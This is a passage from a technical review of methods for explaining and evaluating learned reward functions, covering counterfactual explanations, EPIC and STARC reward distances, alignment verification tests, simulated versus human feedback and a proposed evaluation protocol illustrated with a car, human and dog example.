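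Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, automated part of this work. Their program takes a stretch of behaviour, generates an alternative from the same starting state and shows the average reward of each. For example, a car that drives straight might earn 4 and one that swerves might earn 2, which suggests that the reward function penalises swerving. The program scores the alternatives on six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similarity to the original and short length.

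Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network in place of human participants. The explanations concerned a reward function learned from demonstrations, for a simulated rescue from a burning building. The network saw 800 pairs of trajectories, described by 46 hand-made features, and then predicted the rewards of new ones. It learned most from the explanations produced by the search that scored best on the six criteria, and much less from random alternatives. The correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36 per cent of the variation. The test covered only one learned reward in one environment. Wehner and colleagues note that people, who can compare only a few features at once, may need shorter explanations than a network does.

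These explanations show the reward function's actual outputs, so nobody can fake them by adjusting gradients. But both trajectories in a comparison start in the same state, so only the car's behavior can differ at the start. In a scene with a human and a dog, the program can compare stopping with driving on, but it can't remove the human or the dog. The rewards are 0 and −3 under every set of weights in the car table, so this comparison can't distinguish between those weights.

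### When the explanation loss reaches zero

If the reward is linear in the right features, an explanation loss of zero against a correct oracle gradient determines the weights up to scale, so the reward is right everywhere. For a neural network, zero loss means only that the attributions match at the states where the tester gave feedback. A low loss on ranked explanations is even weaker evidence, because the learner's explanation can go well past the preferred one without raising the loss.

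A tester can hold back some states from training and check the explanations there. This would catch a network that has memorised its explanations, but not the nonlinear car reward, whose gradient is right at every state in the recordings. Checking with a different explanation method can also help. When Heo and colleagues trained one network to shift its Grad-CAM heatmaps to the image border, the shift succeeded on 89 per cent of images when measured with Grad-CAM and on none when measured with plain gradients. But when they targeted another method on a different network, the deception also worked on plain gradients 81 per cent of the time.

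Recent work relies more on changing the input and observing how the output changes. The penalty in Masked IRL (2025) uses a finite step, so a network cannot satisfy it merely by being flat at one point. In 2026, the two-cube experiments and *RewardExplainer* also tested rewards on altered inputs. If the car's reward is wrong in a scene with a dog but no human, the tester can rank stopping above driving on in that scene and add the pair to the training data. The ranking loss can then separate the dog from the human.

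## How success is measured, and what the measures miss

A low explanation loss shows that the learner has fitted the tester's feedback, but not that its reward is safe to use. Researchers therefore also check how well the learned reward ranks new trajectories, how a policy trained on it behaves, or how far it is from the true reward, though a bad reward can score well on any of these measures.

### What each measure can hide

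Ranking accuracy on familiar data doesn't reveal the car's problem, since the weights (−3, 0) order every recorded pair correctly. Shifted data help, but bad weights can still score well above chance. Suppose the test compares four states in which the car drives on an empty road, at a dog, at a human, and at a human with a dog, which the intended weights rank in that order from best to worst. The weights (−5, +2) would make the car drive at dogs, yet they order four of the six pairs correctly. They get those four right because only one of the two states in each pair contains a human.

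Training a policy on the learned reward shows what behaviour the reward leads to, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out two ways this test can mislead. A good reward can fail because the training algorithm did not find the best behaviour. A bad reward can pass because its errors do not affect behaviour in the test environment. For example, if a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent will still correctly go to A. If A is blocked, it will go to C, the worst option. Tien and colleagues dealt with the first problem by also scoring their failed policies with the learned reward. The second problem remains unless researchers also change the environment.

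Averages hide rare disasters, so Mahmud and colleagues also report the worst case over their 60 runs. But if one run in a hundred goes badly wrong, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of the 60 will. When success is measured by counting visits to dangerous states, a parked car gets a perfect score, and hitting a human counts the same as hitting a dog.

The simulations in *Robots That Know What to Ask* measure success by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward rates highest. The pool has 10,000 trajectories, all made by smoothly bending the shortest path between two points. A learned reward can give its highest ratings to good trajectories in this pool and still favour a strange movement that the pool does not contain. Agreement with human reasons is also an imperfect measure, because a plausible reason may have had no influence on the score, as the editing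 tests in *RewardExplainer* showed.

### EPIC: comparing two rewards directly

Gleave and colleagues propose comparing the learned reward with the true one without training a policy. This is hard because two reward functions can have very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is favoured, and neither does potential shaping, which adds reward when the agent enters a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. If $\Phi(s)$ is how promising state $s$ is, a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long trajectory these extra rewards cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

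EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) first removes any shaping. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for moving from state $s$ to a random state by a random action, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all states. The adjusted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$ is

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m$$

For example, suppose two states, home and away, are equally likely and have potentials of 10 and 0, and γ is 0.9. Shaping adds a reward of 9 for moving from away to home. The other three terms contribute −4.5, −4.95 and +0.45, so the total is zero and the shaping cancels out.

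The second step draws many moves from a coverage distribution, which the researcher chooses, and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 if the two rewards rise and fall together, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites.

When the reward of a move depends only on the state it leads to, the first step just subtracts the average reward, a simplification used in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). For the car, suppose the four states above are equally likely. Subtracting the average turns the intended rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −3 into 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The weights (−3, 0) give rewards of 0, 0, −3 and −3, which become 1.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5. The products of matching entries sum to 6, and the squares sum to 5 for the first list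 and 9 for the second, so the correlation is 6/√45 ≈ 0.89 and the distance is 0.23.

The table repeats the calculation for other weights and other coverage distributions.

| Weights (human, dog) | Four states equally likely | 98% empty road or human with dog | Only empty road or human with dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, 0) | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0 |
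| (−5, +2) | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0 |

With coverage that matches the recordings, EPIC misses the error just as ranking accuracy does. The first column has a different problem, which is that EPIC measures how well the numbers correlate and not how much harm the difference does. The weights (−1, −2) are further from the intended ones than (−3, 0) are, but they still make the car stop for both humans and dogs, and their error matters only when the car cannot avoid both. The weights (−3, 0) let the car run over any dog that is alone in its path.

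Gleave and colleagues do prove a limit on the harm. Following the best policy for the learned reward loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}}}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true reward $R$. The factor $K$, which is at least 1, allows for moves that the policies make more often than the coverage distribution does, and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward. For the weights (−3, 0) with all four states equally likely, the limit is at least 6.9/(1 − γ). But the car's rewards lie between −3 and 0, so no policy could lose more than 3/(1 − γ) anyway. The limit becomes useful only at much smaller distances.

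In practice EPIC predicts policy performance better than this limit suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze where policies trained on the true reward scored −5.19. A reward learned from preferences had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and policies trained on it scored −5.57. Two rewards from another method had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies scored −27.3 and −30.7. The ordering held fairly well in a second maze with the wall moved.

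A reward called Mirage was designed to make the distance measure fail. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. When the distance was computed on data from an agent moving at random, which rarely reached that spot, it was only 0.02, but policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Adding an expert's trajectories to the random ones raised the distance to 0.40.

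Very broad coverage also causes problems. EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it includes physically impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that including them means evaluating a learned reward far outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate.

### STARC: taking the environment into account

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. This can happen when an action's outcome is random. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both states has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, but EPIC treats these rewards as different. EPIC's upper bound on the harm from optimizing the wrong reward also depends on the typical size of the reward, which can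 be very large even when the agent's choices hardly affect how much reward it gets.

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that avoid both problems. One version starts with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\right]$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward to expect from state $s$ onwards under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The average runs over the states that action $a$ can actually lead to. The result is how much better or worse the action is than what the fixed policy would do on average. The calculation then divides each reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the two.

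A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the worst possible loss, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance. This loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC cannot provide the lower limit because it ignores the environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, even opposite rewards cause no loss, as Gleave and colleagues note.

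On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC. Reward distances are harder to measure in large environments. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate them from samples, and got 0.90 for two rewards whose true distance was 0 and 1.71 for a reversed reward, where the maximum is 2. The estimates put the five rewards in the right order, but a single estimate would have been hard to interpret. Published scales also need care. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, and puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5. They should be at 0.71, which is half the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1.

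STARC distance takes the environment into account, so it can also miss differences between rewards that matter in other environments. In a simulator where humans and dogs appear only together, the distance between (−2, −1) and (−3, 0) is 0. This is correct for the simulator but wrong for the road, where a human or a dog can appear alone.

Both distances require the true reward, which is unavailable in most real applications. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for it on a large amount of human data. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But a stand-in trained on recordings like the car's would share the error it was meant to detect.

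### A driving test for values

A buyer who wants to know whether a car is safe may need only a pass-or-fail test rather than a distance. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest set of questions that an agent passes only if its values match the tester's. An agent is aligned to within ε if, from every state, its policy earns at most ε less of the tester's reward than the best policy would. The test designer also sets the permitted rates of false passes and false failures. The REVEALE experiments report neither rate.

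Two questions are enough to test the car. Would it rather stop for a dog alone than drive on? If it can avoid either a dog or a human but not both, would it rather avoid the human? An agent that strictly prefers the right answer to both must have a negative weight for the dog and a more negative one for the human. The weights (−3, 0) and (−5, +2) fail the first question, and (−1, −2) fail the second. The preference must be strict because an agent with all-zero weights considers every answer equally good, so it could answer correctly by luck and then behave in any way. If the reward also values saving time, a third question is needed to check that avoiding the dog matters more than avoiding any likely delay.

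A test this short relies on strong assumptions. The tester must know their own reward, the agent must always act to maximise a reward of its own and answer questions according to it, and both rewards must be weighted sums of the same known features. Under these assumptions, Brown and colleagues prove that questions about weights, rewards, values or preferences can verify exact alignment, while watching the agent's actions cannot in general. If the reward is a neural network instead, a correct answer about one dog on one road does not guarantee a correct answer about a different dog or road.

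Mahmud and colleagues object that this kind of test covers only situations that occur in training. The objection applies to a test built from the training environment. Brown and colleagues also consider a tester who can build environments for the purpose, and prove that two such environments can be enough for an infinite family. But the tester must think of a situation, such as a dog alone, before building an environment that contains it.

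### Programs in place of people

In most of the experiments, the feedback comes from a program that has access to the true reward. These experiments don't test how the methods perform when people get tired, misread a question or have no word for a feature. The table shows which experiments had human participants.

| Method | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| REVEALE | None reported | – |
| Gaze loss for T-REX | 4 players | Played Atari games in front of an eye tracker |
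| Feature question, Basu and colleagues | 10 students | Answered questions and judged the resulting driving |
| Descriptions, Peng and colleagues | 36 | Passed on preferences they had been given |
| PREDILECT | 40 | Compared clips, partly with written reasons |
| Two-cube experiments, marked steps, ITERS | None | – |
| Masked IRL | 2 experts | Recorded demonstrations |
| QuickLAP | 15 drivers | Corrected a car and commented |
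| FERL | 12 | Taught assigned features in a simulator |
| ASQ | 12 | Taught a real robot that named the right feature |
| Rationale consistency | Annotators | Wrote the reference reasons |

None of these studies had people look at a feature attribution and decide whether the reward behind it was wrong, which is the tester's whole task in REVEALE.

Recent comparisons of simulated and human feedback concern simpler signals. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated robots on preferences from a program and then from people. The average score over seven data sets fell only from 78.6 to 75.5. The whole drop comes from two data sets with a walking robot, one of which fell from 108.1 to 90.8, while the other five averaged about 75 either way. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular task will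 suffer. (Two of the seven data sets also have identical scores and spreads for the program's preferences, which may be a copying error.)

*Q-OIL* (2026) tested whether simulated people can identify the best learning method. Four people supervised six methods on two robot tasks, stepping in when they thought it necessary. A simulation that intervened according to the robot's progress ranked the six methods in the same order as the real people did, which would happen by chance one time in 720. But a correct order does not show how large the gains will be with real people, and intervening when a robot gets stuck is easier to simulate than explaining why.

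QuickLAP gives the closest evidence on explanations, because adding corrections to language gave a clear benefit only with real drivers, whose comments did not always match a feature.

Researchers can also make simulated teachers that err. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. A stochastic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs 48 per cent of the time when two rewards differ by 0.1 but only 5 per cent when they differ by 3. A mistaken teacher errs at a fixed rate, such as 10 per cent, however obvious the right answer is. The mistaken teacher's errors do more damage to a learner built to handle errors only in close cases. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), performance fell when simulated people made mistakes or gave too much weight to the beginning or end of a clip.

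Relying on the true reward can also make the program a worse judge than a person. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that the true reward gives a weak signal in tasks where rewards are rare. If a robot earns a reward only on reaching its goal, two clips in which it stops short both score zero, even if a person can see that it nearly reached the goal in one of them. The paper also tries rating clips by how far they fall short of expert play.

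For chatbots, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) simulates human choices with a large reward model trained on real ones. The simulated choices are more complex than the much smaller models being trained can represent, which makes the test more realistic. But any bias the reward model has toward long answers becomes part of the "true" reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), academic studies find that synthetic preferences work about as well as human ones, yet leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

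### What else a person could do in the same time

An explanation should be compared with whatever else the person could have done in the time it takes. Most studies instead compare methods with and without explanations using the same number of queries or demonstrations, or add explanations to one method while giving both the same data.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* is one of the few papers that report how long demonstrations took. They averaged 16.6 seconds after the robot had named a feature, 17.3 seconds without guidance and 14.6 seconds after the person had watched the robot. In the time it takes to give ten demonstrations after the robot names a feature, a person could give between nine and ten without guidance, or eleven after watching. These differences could be due to chance, and the times cover only the demonstrations. Over a set of three, watching the robot saves six seconds compared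 with having it name a feature, but the watching itself probably takes longer than that.

No study appears to have measured how many trajectories a person can rank in the time it takes to judge one feature attribution. Peng and colleagues compared how long different queries took, but none of their queries involved an attribution.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the missing number matters. Suppose ranking two explanations takes 30 seconds and ranking two trajectories takes 10. REVEALE's 64 ranked explanations would then take 32 minutes, enough for 192 trajectory rankings. More rankings from the same recordings would add almost nothing, because B-REX stopped improving at 128 trajectories. But ten rankings of a car meeting a dog alone would take under two minutes and make the intended weights about 45 times as likely as (−3, 0). A fair comparison therefore needs two baselines, one that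 spends the time collecting more of the same data and one that spends it on new cases. It should also count the time needed to devise and stage the new cases and to draw up REVEALE's list of features.

### A minimal protocol

A study of a new explanation method could avoid most of these problems with five steps.

1. Test on shifted data. For every pair of features that go together in training, include cases with only one of them, and report the accuracy on these cases separately. For the car, that means a dog alone, a human alone, and a choice between the two. If the study reports EPIC, the coverage distribution should include the same cases.

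2. Train policies on the learned reward and score them with both the true and the learned reward, so that a failed search does not look like a bad reward. If one run in 20 fails badly, it takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen.

3. Let real testers judge the explanations of good and bad rewards without telling them which is which, and count how many bad ones they approve. If they approve none of 29, the true rate of false approvals is probably below 10 per cent, provided that the judgements are independent. Twenty-nine answers from one person are not.

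4. Give every method the same number of minutes of human time, including instructions, watching and preparation. Let one baseline use its minutes for more ordinary rankings or demonstrations, and another for cases that the training data lack.

5. Give deliberately wrong feedback. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) offers a simple recipe, with simulated experts whose β is 1, 0 or −1: reliable, random, or usually wrong. Real testers are more likely to be right about most features and wrong about one, so the study also needs a tester who makes the same mistake every time. For the car, that would be someone who approves a weight of zero for the dog whenever it comes up.
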